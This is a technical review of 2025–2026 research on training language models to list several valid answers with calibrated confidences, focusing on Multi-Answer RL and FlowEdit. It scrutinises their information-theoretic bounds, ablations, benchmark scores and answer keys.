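Adding the confidence penalty hardly changed the set scores, which were 0.77, 0.27 and 1.38, but it showed that prompting alone can be unreliable. A model trained to give a single diagnosis with a confidence scored 0.65 when sampled three times separately, but only 0.49 when prompted for three diagnoses at once.

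The trained model gives different answers within each list, but its lists still often share some answers. Puri and colleagues collected 30 diagnoses per patient, either as ten lists of three or as 30 separate responses from the single-answer model. On average, the ten lists together contained about eight distinct diagnoses, compared with about four in the 30 separate responses.

### Confidence attached to each answer

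A model's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches the model's accuracy, so that answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. To measure this, Puri and colleagues grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The penalty reduced the gap for the first answer from 0.16 to 0.01 on diagnosis and from 0.54 to 0.37 on coding, where it is still large.

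The penalty worked poorly on the incomplete-evidence questions. The gap for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.38 without the penalty. A model trained to give only one answer, with the same kind of penalty, had a gap of 0.13.

Puri and colleagues traced the problem to the model's tendency to make its three confidences add up to 1. The correct answer was in the list less than 30% of the time, so the confidences should have added up to less than 0.3 on average. In this task, the format rule withheld points if the total exceeded 1. Lower totals would have reduced the penalty, but the model didn't learn to give them.

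A diagnosis example in the paper shows the same pattern. A 61-year-old man has a fever, chest pain and a bloody cough. The model listed pulmonary embolism with a confidence of 0.45, pneumonia with 0.35 and tuberculosis with 0.20, which add up to 1. The dataset accepts pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism, so the highest confidence went to the only wrong answer. Because two of the three were right, perfect confidences would have added up to 2.

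When premises conflict, a confidence could mean either the chance that a total follows from one of the hypotheses or the chance that the shop will charge that amount. Under the first meaning, all four of Sarah's totals should get a confidence of 1, while under the second, the four confidences can't add up to more than 1. The Brier penalty trains the model to use whichever meaning the stored answers imply, so a model trained on complete sets of valid answers should learn to put nearly 100% beside every total. Sarah might then read each percentage as the chance that the shop will charge her that amount.

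### What the scores measure

Puri and colleagues define coverage as the number of correct answers in a list divided by K, the length of the list, which this report has so far called validity. True coverage would divide by the number of answers in the stored set. For the 61-year-old patient, that set contains nine conditions, so a list of three can cover at most a third of them. Two of the model's three answers were correct, so its list had a validity of 67% and a true coverage of 22%.

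Some of the published scores don't fit this definition. The coding score of 1.35 can't be a share, because a share never exceeds 1, but it makes sense as the average number of correct programs in a set of three. The score of 0.27 on the incomplete-evidence questions also looks like a count. Each question has only one correct answer, so if 27% of the listed answers were correct, 81% of the lists would contain the correct answer, but Puri and colleagues report that fewer than 30% did.

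The diagnosis score is harder to interpret because 0.79 could be a share or a count. If it is the share of listed diagnoses that are correct, an average list of three contains 2.37 correct diagnoses. The first is right only 42% of the time, so the second and third would have to be right about 97% of the time, even though Puri and colleagues found that the model treats its first answer as the most likely. If 0.79 is a count, the average list contains less than one correct diagnosis.

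The paper's main text reports that the number of correct diagnoses rises with the length of the list, but in an appendix the score falls from 0.78 for lists of two to 0.62 for lists of five. Both can be true only if the appendix gives shares rather than counts. The appendix also reports 0.68 for lists of three, not 0.79. Multi-Answer RL still does better than single-answer training in the main comparison, but these figures don't show how many more correct diagnoses it finds.

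The measure of variety in programs has a different weakness. It counts two programs as different if their code is structured differently, even when they use the same method. In the paper's example, three programs are meant to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. The first and third both convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in which intermediate results they store. The second repeatedly divides by ten, so the three programs use only two methods. The second program also counts no digits in 0, so it would wrongly report that 0 and 5 have different lengths.

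The fixed length of the list is a problem for conflicting premises, because the number of valid answers varies. A model that must give three answers would leave out one of Sarah's four totals. If a question asked for x given x = 3, y = 4 and x + y = 8, the model would have to invent a third answer, because only 3 and 4 are valid. The basic reward doesn't penalize wrong answers, and the version with confidences doesn't penalize the extra answer if the model gives it a confidence of 0. Neither version trains a model to recognize when its list is complete.

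The reward also doesn't depend on the reasons for each answer. The numbered slots contain only final answers, so a list of four amounts would receive the full reward without showing which price and discount lead to each. Sarah wouldn't know what to ask the clerk to find out which amount she would pay.

### Other ways to reward a set

A reward can let the length of the list vary if it penalizes both missing and wrong answers. *A²Search* (2025) does this for questions with several reference answers, using a reward based on F1, which combines validity and coverage. The backpack question has four valid totals. A reply of $42.52, $38.20 and the invalid $47.00 would have an F1 of 0.57. Listing all four valid totals would raise F1 to 1, and then adding $47.00 would lower it to 0.89. This reward suits conflicting premises better than a fixed K, but it depends on a complete set of reference answers.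 If the reference set lacked $45.76, the model would lose reward for including it.

Other methods reward a group of separate responses. CARing, a diagnosis system that Kaisong Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, splits the credit for a correct answer equally among the responses that give it, as Sinha and colleagues did with HypoSpace's puzzles. If three responses give $42.52 and one gives $38.20, the first three earn a third of a point each and the fourth earns a full point. The total, 2, is the number of distinct correct answers. *Poly-EPO* (2026) describes a framework in which every response in a group gets the same reward, based on the group as a whole, so a response that repeats a common answer gets as much credit as one that adds a rare answer.

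A reward of this kind can't reinforce an answer that the model never produces during training. CARing deals with this by taking the reasoning from one of the model's responses, replacing the final diagnosis with another correct one, and training the model to give that diagnosis. The reasoning may not support the new diagnosis, which would be a serious flaw for questions with conflicting premises, where each answer has to follow from its own hypothesis.

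CARing's results do measure coverage of the full set of answers. It ranked the diagnoses a patient might receive at the next hospital visit, and its top 30 included about 46% of the actual diagnoses in each of two collections of records. But it combined the rankings from several reasoning attempts, so the 46% doesn't measure how well a single attempt does.

*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) builds directly on Multi-Answer RL. It keeps the list of answers in a single response but changes how training scores the list. The paper found that the answers in Multi-Answer RL's lists soon stopped becoming more varied in which goals they met. Its method scores each answer separately on each goal. It then draws random weights for the goals, takes the highest weighted score in the list, and averages that score over many draws.

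In the camping checklist example, the 60-item list meets the requirement to name every item, and the 49-item list meets the word limit. If both requirements always have equal weight, each list scores 0.5, and offering both doesn't raise the score. If the weights are random, two copies of the same list still average 0.5, but one of each averages 0.75, because the list that scores higher in each draw is the one that counts.

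Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested this method on tasks including mazes, multi-step questions and software tool calls. When each method was scored on the best of many candidates, it matched or beat the strongest methods that use a single combined score. The researchers didn't test whether the lists contained every valid answer.

The method could in principle apply to conflicting premises if each condition counted as a separate goal. Each of Sarah's four totals satisfies a different combination of price and discount, so each would be the best answer under some weighting of the goals. If totals were scored only on whether they were valid, all four would score the same, and the method would not reward listing more than one. The lists in the main experiments also had only three answers, so one of Sarah's totals would be missing.

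## How does FlowEdit keep a separate line of reasoning for each hypothesis?

FlowEdit is a training method that Tang and colleagues published in July 2026. A model learns from worked examples to write an analysis of the conflict and then a branch for each hypothesis. Training also adds a penalty on the model's internal activations, meant to tie each hypothesis to its own answer and limit what different hypotheses share. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the penalty raised the proportion of problems with a completely correct set of answers from about 0.34 to 0.40. However, the theory behind the penalty has gaps. The lines of reasoning are also not strictly separate, because the model writes the branches in sequence, with access to the earlier ones.

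### The format and the activations

FlowEdit uses six new tokens to mark the parts of a response. Two of them open and close the analysis. Each branch consists of an opening marker, a hypothesis, a separator, an answer and a closing marker. After any branch, the model can either open another or write an end marker, so it sets the number of branches. Multi-Answer RL instead fixes that number in the prompt.

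Tang and colleagues use the model's activations at four of these markers:

| Marker | Text the model has processed by then | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the analysis | The question | x |
| Close of the analysis | The question and the analysis | a |
| Separator in branch k | All of the above, any earlier branches and hypothesis k | hₖ |
| Close of branch k | All of the above and answer k | yₖ |

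In the first branch of the backpack question, h₁ comes right after the statement that the $40 tag and the 20% discount are correct, and y₁ comes right after the total of $42.52.

The table also shows why the branches are not independent. *Visual Para-Thinker* (2026) defines *reasoning path isolation* to mean that the contents of one path don't affect another path's activations or tokens. Ordinary attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, doesn't provide this. *ParaThinker* achieves it by blocking attention between paths until the model writes a final summary. *Parallel-R1* (2025) describes one version with such a block and one without, and warns that information can leak between paths in the version without it.

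FlowEdit doesn't prevent the model from using earlier branches when it writes later ones. This can help a model avoid repeats, as GPT-5 did in HypoSpace when it was given its earlier proposals. But if the first branch in the backpack example used the wrong sales tax, the other three could copy the mistake.

### Two aims in terms of information

Information theory measures uncertainty in *bits*. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty, and four equally likely totals have two. The *mutual information* between two things, I(A; B), is how much learning A reduces the uncertainty about B. If Sarah learns which price tag is right, two possible totals remain instead of four, so learning the price reduces her uncertainty about the total by one bit.

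*Conditional mutual information*, I(A; B | C), is how much learning B reduces uncertainty about A for someone who already knows C. If Sarah already knows the discount, learning the price removes her remaining uncertainty about the total, but hearing the price a second time removes none.

FlowEdit has two aims:

raise I(hₖ; yₖ | a) for every branch k

lower I(hᵢ; hⱼ | a, m) for every pair of branches i < j

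The first aim, *flow sufficiency*, is that each hypothesis should determine its answer. The backpack analysis mentions both prices and both discounts, so the total can't be determined without a hypothesis. If hₖ added nothing to the analysis, stating it would have no effect on the answer. But a high value doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The model has already processed the hypothesis when it reaches yₖ, so it could satisfy this aim by carrying "$40 and 20%" forward and still get the total wrong.

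The second aim, *flow separation*, is for two hypotheses to share little beyond the common analysis. In the formula, m is the average activation of the hypotheses before branch i. Tang and colleagues include it because later activations inevitably depend on earlier text, and they don't want to penalize the model for that. But no hypothesis comes before the first, so m is zero for any pair that includes the first hypothesis. A response with two branches has only one such pair, so m does nothing to offset the first branch's influence on the second.

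Mutual information also measures dependence, which is different from similarity. Suppose a response has to give a branch for each of the two backpack prices:

| How the response picks the two prices | Information shared | Are both prices covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Always $40, then $50 | 0 bits | Yes |
| Always $40, then $40 again | 0 bits | No |
| The first at random, then the other one | 1 bit | Yes |
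| The first at random, then the same one again | 1 bit | No |
| Both at random | 0 bits | Half the time |

In the third row, a reader can infer the second price from the first because the response avoids repeating itself. Low mutual information is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for distinct branches.

### A lower bound for one aim and an upper bound for the other

Calculating mutual information exactly is rarely possible for activations with thousands of numbers, so FlowEdit uses estimates that should always lie on one side of the true value. To increase mutual information, one can raise a *lower bound*, because the true value can never be below it. Decreasing mutual information requires an *upper bound*, because the true value could stay the same while a lower bound fell.

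The lower bound is *InfoNCE*, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced. A small scoring network receives the analysis, a hypothesis and N candidate answers, all as activations, and gives each candidate a probability of being the right match. The estimate is

InfoNCE = average of log₂(N × probability of the right answer)

With the four backpack totals as candidates, random guessing gives the right total a probability of 25%, so the estimate is zero bits. A probability of 70% gives 1.49 bits, and certainty gives 2 bits. With N candidates, the estimate can't exceed log₂ N bits, even when the true amount of information is higher.

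The upper bound is *CLUB*, from Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*. Another small network predicts one hypothesis's activation from that of an earlier hypothesis, together with a and m. The estimate compares how well the prediction fits the real activation and a substitute:

CLUB = average log-probability of the real hⱼ − average log-probability of a substitute hⱼ

If hᵢ reveals a lot about hⱼ, the prediction fits the real hⱼ much better. Cheng and colleagues prove that, when the network's probabilities are exactly right, this difference in fit is an upper bound on how much hᵢ reveals about hⱼ.

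Training then minimizes

total loss = generation loss + 0.1 × (average clipped CLUB − average InfoNCE)

The generation loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the reference analysis, hypotheses and answers. "Clipped" means FlowEdit counts any CLUB estimate above 1 as 1 and any below −1 as −1. Both estimates also use activations from the reference text, where the hypotheses are already distinct. The penalty can therefore change how the model represents different hypotheses, but FlowEdit never applies it to a response in which the model has repeated a hypothesis.

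### Why the analysis is a better baseline than the question

Two hypotheses for the same question always have something in common, so the separation term needs a baseline. Tang and colleagues use the activation at the end of the analysis, a, as the baseline instead of the one at the end of the question, x. Their Proposition 1 compares the two baselines.

Suppose the backpack question doesn't determine which price a response will use first. Someone who knows only the question then learns one bit about the second hypothesis from the first, as in the third row of the table above. If the analysis settles the order, someone who has also read the analysis already knows both hypotheses, so neither provides any further information about the other.

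Let I* be the information that two hypotheses share when the full text of the question and analysis is known. Let I* + Δ be the information they share when only the text of the question is known. In this example, I* is 0 and Δ is 1 bit. The proposition assumes that a and x are good summaries. Someone who knows a could learn at most ε_a more about the two hypotheses from the full text of the question and analysis. Likewise, someone who knows x could learn at most ε_x more from the text of the question. It follows that

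I(hᵢ; hⱼ | a) is within ε_a of I*

I(hᵢ; hⱼ | x) is within ε_x of I* + Δ

I(hᵢ; hⱼ | x) − I(hᵢ; hⱼ | a) ≥ Δ − (ε_a + ε_x)

The proof uses the chain rule, by which the information from two sources equals the information from one plus whatever the other adds, whichever comes first. Applying the rule in both orders shows that I(hᵢ; hⱼ | a) and I* differ by the gap between two numbers that both lie between 0 and ε_a. The same steps work for x.

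If Δ is 1 bit and each summary loses at most 0.1 bits, the question leaves at least 0.8 bits more shared information than the analysis does. A penalty based on the question would also penalize that extra information. Tang and colleagues argue that this would push the model to discard information about how the analysis divides the hypotheses.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends on values that Tang and colleagues did not measure. If each summary lost 0.6 bits, the guaranteed minimum difference would be −0.2, so the proof would not guarantee any difference. Δ also need not be positive. For example, two coin flips share no information, but once you know whether they match, either flip reveals the other. In their appendix, Tang and colleagues treat a nonnegative Δ as a property of how they built the dataset. The proposition also covers only a, whereas the penalty uses a together with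 m for pairs that don't include the first branch.

When the analysis doesn't determine the order, the shared bit remains in I*, and the penalty applies to it. In the backpack example, that bit keeps the second branch from repeating the first.

### Do the estimates match the theory?

InfoNCE compares the right answer with wrong ones. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (Sordoni, Dziri and colleagues, 2021) shows that to bound *conditional* information, the wrong answers must come from the distribution given the same condition. For FlowEdit, this means they must come from the same analysis, but FlowEdit takes them from any other branch in the minibatch (the small group of problems that a processor handles together), including branches that belong to a different problem.

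If the two candidates are $42.52 for the backpack and $43,200 for a warehouse foundation, the scoring network can match the first to the backpack analysis by topic alone. The estimate could then reach one bit even if the hypothesis added no information. It would therefore be a lower bound on the information that the analysis and hypothesis together provide about the answer, not on the conditional information. Sordoni and colleagues describe the same limitation in one of their own estimates. Wrong answers from the same problem are a better test because the network has to use the hypothesis to rule them out, but a problem with only one branch has no such answers.

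The minibatches are also small. Each processor handles two problems at a time, with one to four branches each. If it compares only those branches, it has two to eight candidates, and the estimate can't exceed one bit with two candidates or three bits with eight. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that InfoNCE can fall well short of the true value even when that value is within the limit. When the true value is 2 bits, its estimate is at most 1.19 bits with four independently sampled candidates and 1.93 bits with 64.

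The upper bound has a different weakness: Cheng and colleagues note that CLUB "no longer guarantees" an upper bound once a learned network replaces the true probabilities. They prove that it is still an upper bound if the network's distribution is closer to the real pairs than to unrelated ones. Otherwise, the estimate is off by less than the network's error. FlowEdit's network has two layers and predicts a single bell curve for each number in the activation. If it ignored hᵢ completely, the estimate would be zero no matter how much the two hypotheses shared. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is only as good as the network, and they update the network three times for every update of the language model. They don't report how accurate the network became.

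CLUB's substitutes should also share the same conditions as the real pair. In *Neural Estimators for Conditional Mutual Information Using Nearest Neighbors Sampling*, Molavipour, Bassi and Skoglund (2020) explain that such samples are hard to get and that simple shuffling gives the wrong distribution. They therefore swap values only between examples with similar conditions. FlowEdit shuffles each hⱼ together with its baseline, so the network may have to predict a warehouse hypothesis from a backpack hypothesis and a warehouse analysis. If the network were exact for real pairs, the result would still be an upper bound, but it could be a very loose one because part of it would reflect the mismatch in topic instead of overlap between hypotheses.

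Clipping weakens the bound further. CLUB's estimates here are in *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Estimates of 3 nats and 2 nats both count as 1, so the loss gives no incentive to separate the pairs that appear to overlap most. It also rewards pushing estimates below zero, down to −1, although mutual information is never negative. Tang and colleagues use clipping because estimates from so few pairs are noisy, and an extreme value could disrupt training.

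Measuring information in activations has a more basic problem. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) studied networks that always compute the same activations from the same input. In typical networks of this kind, the information a layer contains about a discrete input, such as text, doesn't depend on the weights, because tiny differences in the activations preserve the input. This is true even when a practical estimate suggests that information has disappeared.

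The proof is for simpler networks than language models, and FlowEdit's training adds a little randomness. But the reasoning suggests that hⱼ could preserve nearly all the earlier text, including hypothesis i. The exact mutual information would then depend mainly on the training text, which the penalty can't change. The penalty can still change how easily a small network recovers one hypothesis from another.

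The penalty may still be useful. Ryu and colleagues found that more accurate information estimates did not improve the representations that similar methods learn, so these methods can work for reasons other than the bound. But the case for FlowEdit rests more on experiments than on the proposition.

### Building the problems and training the models

Tang and colleagues generated their 5,000 problems with a single language model, in four stages:

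1. **Design.** The model receives a number of branches from one to four, a topic and a difficulty level. It chooses the conflicting quantity, gives it one value per branch and plans a calculation of several steps.
2. **Writing.** It turns the plan into a word problem, writes the shared analysis and lists which conditions each branch trusts and discards.
3. **Solving.** It solves each branch in a separate call, using only the conditions that branch trusts.
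4. **Checking.** It checks the logic and consistency of each branch, and a separate program recalculates the arithmetic. The researchers then remove duplicates and inspect a random sample by hand.

The plan sets the number of valid answers before the problem is written. The answer key therefore contains the branches in the model's plan, and nobody searched the finished problem for other maximal consistent subsets.

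Some problems have a single branch, so that a model can't learn to always list several. In one, a jar has five blue marbles, and someone adds red ones in batches of eight, four and three. The running totals of 12 and 15 red marbles look like competing figures but are consistent. The task is to count the ways of drawing three marbles with at least one blue, and the only answer is 1,140 − 455 = 685.

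Tang and colleagues trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. Training lasted 2,000 steps of 16 problems each, or about seven passes through the 4,500 training problems. They used the other 500 problems, the validation set, both to choose the best version of each model and to report its score, which tends to make scores slightly too high.

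The penalty acts only on branches that already exist, so it doesn't train the model to decide when to branch. Tang and colleagues name this as a limitation. The model learns when to open another branch or stop only by imitating the examples. The prompt also helps by describing the problems as ill-posed and calling for every valid interpretation, but it specifies one branch for a problem without a real contradiction.

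### What each part of the penalty contributes

Tang and colleagues ran an *ablation* on the 3B model, a test that removes part of a method to see how much it matters. An exact match requires the response to contain every valid answer and no others. Information recovery gives partial credit, dividing the number of correct answers by the number of answers given or the number of valid answers, whichever is larger. The scores below are averages over the three domains: pure mathematics, daily life and applications.

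| Training | Exact match | Information recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Full FlowEdit | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Without separation | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Without sufficiency | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Question as the baseline for separation | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Without either part of the penalty | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on examples in the new format, which raised the exact-match score from 0.04 with only a prompt to 0.34. Adding the penalty raised it to 0.40.

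The two parts seem to work only together. Sufficiency alone added about 0.02, and separation alone added nothing. Tang and colleagues suggest that without sufficiency, separation pushes the hypotheses apart in directions unrelated to their answers. Using the question as the baseline scored lower than leaving separation out, which fits their argument for using the analysis instead. But this doesn't confirm the proposition, because the experiment measured answers and not shared information.

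These differences are small for a validation set of 500 problems, where chance alone could shift a single score by about 0.04. The paper also reports different domain scores for the full model in the ablation (0.39, 0.42 and 0.38) and in the main results (0.37, 0.37 and 0.44). The largest discrepancy is 0.06, which equals the average gain from the penalty, so the ablation is at most weak evidence that the penalty helps.

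For the 4B model, Tang and colleagues varied the penalty's weight from 0.05 to 0.20 and got the best exact-match score, 0.508, at 0.10. The score was 0.500 at 0.05 and 0.474 at 0.20, with a sharp temporary drop during training at 0.20. They didn't report a run with a weight of zero, so the results don't show whether the penalty helped this model.

### Uncertainty at the start of a branch

Tang and colleagues also looked for signs of the penalty in the *entropy* of the next token, which measures how uncertain the model is about what to write. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and two bits when four are equally likely. They ran each model on the reference responses and measured the entropy over the first ten tokens after each branch opens and the first ten after each separator, where the answer begins.

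When a problem had several branches, the trained 4B model was almost certain about the answer tokens, much more so than the original model. At the start of a branch, it was less certain than the original. This gap grew as the number of branches rose from two to four, and there was no gap with only one branch. Tang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that several hypotheses remain likely when the model chooses one, and that it then commits to the answer.

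The comparison can't show that the penalty caused the pattern. The original model had never been trained on the markers or the format, so ordinary fine-tuning alone might have produced the same pattern. The right comparison would be a model that had the same training without the penalty.

High entropy at a branch opening is also not unusual. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that, in ordinary reasoning, a small share of tokens have high entropy and act as forks, many of them connecting words such as "however" and "since". *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) warns that entropy mixes uncertainty about content with uncertainty about connecting words and formatting. High entropy after a branch opens may therefore mean that the model is choosing between two prices, or just between the words "Assume" and "Suppose".

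Even uncertainty about the hypothesis would be hard to interpret. If a model listed the four backpack hypotheses in random order, it would have two bits of uncertainty before the first branch and none before the fourth, when only one hypothesis was left. A model that always listed them in the same order would never have any uncertainty, although its response would be just as complete.

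## Does FlowEdit recover the full set of valid answers?

FlowEdit's best model gives every valid answer and no others for slightly under half of the problems in its developers' test, well above the scores they report for prompted models from 2025. But some of the scores are inconsistent with the test that Tang and colleagues describe, and two of the four problems they print have doubtful answer keys. No independent replication or critique seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

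### Two ways to score a set of answers

*Exact-set match* accepts only the full set of valid answers with no others, while *information recovery* gives partial credit:

information recovery = number of correct answers / max(number of answers given, number of valid answers)

The table applies both to the backpack question, which has four valid totals.

| Response | Exact-set match | Information recovery | Coverage | Validity |
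|---|---|---|---|---|
| One valid total | 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 25% | 100% |
| Three valid totals and one invalid | 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 75% | 75% |
| Four valid totals and four invalid | 0 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 100% | 50% |
| Four valid totals | 1 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

Information recovery is the lower of coverage and validity, so a model can't raise it by listing as many numbers as possible. But a score of 0.50 could mean that half the valid totals are missing or that half the listed totals are wrong.

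Neither measure checks the hypotheses. A response that paired $42.52 with the 30% discount and $38.20 with the 20% discount would score the same as one that paired them correctly, but it would mislead Sarah about which total each discount gives.

### The main result

These scores are averages across the dataset's three domains. All the models received the same prompt, which asked for every valid interpretation.

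| Model | Exact-set match | Information recovery |
|---|---|---|
| FlowEdit, Qwen3 4B | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| FlowEdit, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompted | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Tang and colleagues describe the rise from 0.28 to 0.47 as a 68% improvement, which is a relative figure. The absolute difference is 19 percentage points, and with 500 problems, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. On information recovery, the lead is 10 points, and Qwen3 4B, before any training, ties with the best closed models.

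The trained 4B model misses the exact set on 53% of problems, yet its information recovery is only 0.04 higher than its exact-match score. If its responses never list more than four answers, any response with at least one valid answer earns at least 0.25 for information recovery. Partly correct sets then make up at most about 16% of responses (0.04 / 0.25), and at least 37% of responses contain no valid answer. Wrong calculations or unreadable responses therefore seem to be a bigger problem than missing branches.

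In the ablation, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the 3B model's improvement. The remaining 0.06 or so, credited to the penalty, is hard to determine precisely because the paper's averages are inconsistent. It reports averages of 0.39 for the 3B model and 0.47 for the 4B model, but the training curves peak at 0.444 and 0.508. A different weighting of the domains can't easily explain this, because the 3B model's domain scores are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.44, so an average of 0.444 would require nearly all the problems to be applications.

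### Results by number of valid answers

Tang and colleagues also report that the gains grow with the number of valid answers. The table shows the 4B model's exact-match scores when prompted and after FlowEdit training.

| Valid answers | Pure mathematics | Daily life | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 → 0.33 | 0.13 → 0.27 | 0.16 → 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.10 → 0.40 | 0.32 → 0.54 | 0.31 → 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.33 → 0.67 | 0.37 → 0.61 | 0.54 → 0.79 |
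| 4 | 0.55 → 0.55 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.60 → 0.60 |

Training made no difference on problems with four answers, where silent commitment leaves out the most answers. FlowEdit's lead over the best closed model also doesn't grow steadily with the number of answers. In the three domains, it is 20, 27 and 13 points for problems with two answers, but 12, 0 and 13 points for problems with four. On pure-mathematics problems with three answers, GPT-5 outscored FlowEdit, 0.89 to 0.67.

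Some of these comparisons involve very few problems. All twelve exact-match scores for pure mathematics problems with three answers are multiples of one-ninth, which suggests that there were nine such problems. If so, GPT-5 found the exact set of answers for eight of them, and FlowEdit for six.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are too narrow for such small tests, and they recommend alternatives, including the Wilson interval. The 95% Wilson interval is 57% to 98% for a score of eight out of nine and 35% to 88% for six out of nine, so nine problems are too few to tell which model is better. Nearly all the scores for daily-life problems with four answers are multiples of one-seventh, so the 0.57 in the table probably means four problems out of seven, which has an interval of 25% to 84%.

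### Scores that don't fit the test

Tang and colleagues also tested the untrained models with a "blind" prompt, which doesn't mention conflicts and asks for a single answer. With this prompt, Qwen3 4B scored between 0.54 and 0.61 on problems with four answers, but only 0.14 to 0.19 on sound problems, which have one. A single answer can't exactly match a set of four. The model may have put several totals in the answer field, but it is hard to see why a small untrained model would, without being told to, find all four answers more often than it solved an ordinary problem.

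GPT-5's results are also odd. It scored only 0.19 on sound pure-mathematics problems with either prompt, although it did very well on those with three answers. The only sound problem the paper prints, about drawing marbles from a jar, is at middle-school level.

One possible cause is that the grading program counts more answers in a reply than the model gave. If a model gives one answer to a problem with one valid answer, its scores for exact match and information recovery must be equal. But on sound application problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 with the blind prompt scored 0.20 on exact match and 0.41 on information recovery. The program must have found extra answers in many of these replies, perhaps because it counted intermediate figures. Wrong answer keys and replies that ran out of tokens could also lower scores on sound problems. Tang and colleagues state token limits for the Qwen models but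 not for the closed ones.

The results for problems with four answers are also inconsistent. The paper describes the domain averages as weighted, but this is possible only if pure mathematics and applications each have about ten such problems or fewer. With ten problems, one success would give a score of 0.10, yet the untrained 3B model scores 0.02 to 0.04 there. These columns may come from other problems or from many repeated runs.

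If the grading program misreads replies that aren't in its expected format, part of FlowEdit's measured gain may come from learning that format. The evidence so far doesn't prove that this affected FlowEdit's own scores, but the models' raw replies would show whether it did.

### Surplus answers to sound questions

A model trained to list alternatives may invent them when a question has only one answer. Tang and colleagues write that their two measures, exact match and information recovery, are equal on such questions, but this is true only if the model never adds an extra answer to the right one. A reply with the right answer and one wrong answer scores 0 on exact match and 0.5 on information recovery.

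For the trained 3B model, the two scores are the same in every domain, at 0.43, 0.33 and 0.41. So when the model gave the correct answer to a sound problem, it almost never added extra answers, but it failed to give the correct answer to most of these problems.

Prompted models appear to add far more surplus answers. When prompted for every interpretation of sound application problems, Haiku scored 0.32 on exact match and 0.55 on information recovery. A reply that adds surplus answers to the correct one scores at most 0.5 on information recovery, so at least 46% of Haiku's replies must have done this, unless the grading program created some of the surplus. The prompt described every problem as ill-posed, which may have encouraged the extra answers.

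The closest independent evidence comes from *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, in which Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to list the possible interpretations of a request and give an answer for each. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding coverage on ambiguous requests and validity on clear ones. They also fine-tuned a copy on examples. In the table, "All answers found" ignores surplus answers, so it is easier to achieve than an exact match.

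| Task and method | Ambiguous requests: all answers found | Clear requests: listed answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, prompted | 45.5% | 40.6% |
| Conversation, fine-tuned | 20.3% | 70.6% |
| Conversation, reinforcement learning | 61.0% | 40.7% |
| Database queries, prompted | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Database queries, fine-tuned | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| Database queries, reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 74.7% |

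In the conversation task, about three-fifths of the answers to clear questions were still extra or wrong after reinforcement learning, even though the reward penalized such answers. The fine-tuned model gave fewer wrong answers to clear questions but missed many valid answers to ambiguous ones. For database queries, training improved both measures, perhaps because running a query gives a more reliable reward than comparing words.

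Saparina and Lapata also had three people judge whether each interpretation supported its answer. The three agreed that it did in 90.0% of judgments for conversation and 91.7% for database queries. FlowEdit's scores don't include such a check, although FlowEdit is meant to tie each answer to a hypothesis.

### Two doubtful answer keys

The answer key for the warehouse problem lists $43,200 under the plans and $54,000 under the building code. But there are three ways to remove the contradiction with as few changes as possible:

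| Condition dropped | What follows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The code's 15-meter minimum | The width is 12 meters | $43,200 |
| The plans' 60% ratio | The width is at least 15 meters | $54,000 or more |
| The 20-meter length | The length is at least 25 meters, so that 60% of it reaches 15 | $67,500 or more |

Under the paper's definition, only $43,200 is valid, because the other two cases don't determine a single cost. If we assume the builder chooses the cheapest foundation allowed, all three amounts are valid. Neither reading gives the two answers in the key. A model that found all three would score 0 on exact match and 0.67 on information recovery.

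Changing "at least 15 meters" to "exactly 15 meters" would give each case a single cost, but there would still be three cases. To justify an answer key with two answers, the problem would also have to specify that the length is certain.

The savings problem leaves open only which of three amounts Sarah invests, so it isn't ill-posed under the paper's definition, even though its answer key lists three answers. A reply that gave her final balance as 1.16 times the amount she invests would cover all three amounts but score zero.

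The dataset's automatic checks did not look for missing branches, and two of the four printed examples have errors in their answer keys. Four examples are too few to estimate how many keys are wrong, but these errors are a good reason to recompute the rest.

### New questions and a separate test set

Tang and colleagues chose their checkpoint, or saved version of the model, by its validation score. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured how much this method improves accuracy on new questions. Across 60 fine-tuning runs on mathematics, the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on about 300 validation examples beat the final checkpoint on separate questions by an average of 0.01 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. A higher validation score may therefore not mean higher accuracy on new questions.

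In a larger set of 75 runs, the best and worst checkpoints typically differed by 3.5 points. If FlowEdit's training is similar, the choice of checkpoint can't explain a 19-point lead, but it could affect the six points credited to the penalty.

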